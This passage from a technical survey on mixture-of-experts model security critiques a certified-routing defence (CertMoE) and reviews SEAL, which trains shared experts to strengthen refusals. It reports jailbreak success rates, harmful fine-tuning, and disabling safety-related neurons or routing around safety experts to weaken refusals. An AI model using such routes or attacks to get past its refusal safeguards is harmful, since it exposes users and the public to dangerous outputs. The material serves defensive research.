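Wang and colleagues attribute RanMASK's violations to changing routes, which they say turn the certified model into a different function. But randomised smoothing requires only that the same masked text always produce the same answer, whatever route it takes, and this is also true of a model with experts when batch effects and rounding do not interfere. The estimates of β and γ are another possible cause. The tests hid only 20% of the words, so a single replaced word would be visible in about 80% of the copies. If β and γ were set to the cautious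 value of 1, the required gap would be 1.6, which is impossible because two shares can differ by at most 1. A certificate in these tests therefore depends on a lower estimate, but that estimate is based only on the original text and does not measure how the model will respond to the attacker's words.

The results for different pool sizes also raise doubts about the guarantee. On film reviews with Qwen1.5-MoE, attacks violated 6.3% of the certificates when the pool held a fifth of the experts (the figure in the table), 44.9% with two fifths and 48.2% with three fifths. The last two rates are higher than with RanMASK alone. A valid certificate with 90% confidence should rarely fail at any pool size. Wang and colleagues chose the size on texts separate from the test set, but the good results still depend on that choice. Because the pool is based on counts over the whole text, it may also leave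 out experts that only a few tokens use, and the smaller network can then give a different answer from the original model even without an attack.

CertMoE takes about twice as long as RanMASK because it repeats RanMASK's sampling for the routes. RanMASK uses 600 masked copies of each text, 100 to choose the answer and 500 to certify it, so a CertMoE certificate takes on the order of 1,200 runs of the model. This makes the method more suitable for auditing selected inputs than for protecting live traffic. The certificate covers only the majority vote, not the answer from a single ordinary run, and it applies only to classification and to attacks that replace words. So far, the evidence that checking routes can identify unstable texts is stronger than the evidence that CertMoE's stated confidence holds.

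### Keeping essential functions outside the gate

If a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on particular experts, a route that avoids those experts can weaken it. Designers can reduce this dependence by placing the function in a part of the network that runs on every input. Many recent MoE models have such a part, called shared experts. The layer's output is then

h(x) = Σ gₛ(x) + Σ rₑ(x)·fₑ(x),

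where the gₛ are shared experts, the fₑ are ordinary "routed" experts, and rₑ is 1 if the router selects expert e and 0 otherwise. The first sum does not depend on the router's choice.

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trains small additions to the shared experts on 41,251 pairs of responses, teaching the model to prefer the safer response in each pair. The additions make up at most 0.25% of the model's parameters, and the training leaves the router and the routed experts unchanged. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered before and after this training. Jailbreaks are prompts written to bypass refusals. In the fine-tuning test, the attacker first trained the model on 300 harmful examples. The last column is the average score on five general benchmarks.

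| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% | 69.6 → 69.2 |

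The training helped in every case with little loss of general ability, but the models still answered many jailbreaks, and answered more after harmful fine-tuning. Additional safety training might help anywhere in a model, so these results alone do not show that the shared experts were the right place for it. Meng and colleagues tested this on Qwen1.5-MoE with SEAL++, a version that also protects neurons already involved in refusals. Training the shared experts reduced the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered to 13.1%, compared with 22.2% for three routed experts with about the same number of parameters and 18.8% for ten routed experts. Training the shared experts and three routed ones together reduced it to 8.2%, so the two approaches can complement each other.

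A shared expert runs on every token, but it may not determine the answer, because the layer adds its output to that of the routed experts. SEAL failed most clearly on Qwen3.5, whose shared expert is only about a tenth as wide as Qwen1.5's. When an attacker disabled safety-related neurons in the routed experts, the original model answered 5.9% of plain harmful requests and the SEAL model answered 13.2%. Meng and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the routed experts contributed to safety. They did not test an attack that changes the router's choices directly, where a function outside the gate should help most. The method also requires a shared expert, which Mixtral and some other models lack.

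### What each defence covers

The next table compares the general defences by the harm they address. It also includes padding, information-flow control, and the check that a batch keeps its users apart.

| Defence | Wrong answers | Cost and delay | Interference between users | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work budget | No, and it can cause them on hard inputs | Limits the work after the cap | Limits delay if it covers each user and the shared total | No, and reaching the limit may be visible |
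| Fixed computation | Prevents errors caused by a changed route | Prevents extra work but gives up the saving | Prevents delay from extra work in the fixed stage | Hides the route but not all timing differences |
| Certified routing | Aims to rule them out for small text changes | No, and a certificate takes many runs | No | No |
| Essential functions outside the gate | Makes one chosen function less dependent on the route | No | No | No |
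| Information-flow control | No | No | Detects or blocks data flow between users | Covers outputs but not timing |
| Padding | No | Adds data or delay | No | Hides sizes or times if the padding is uniform |
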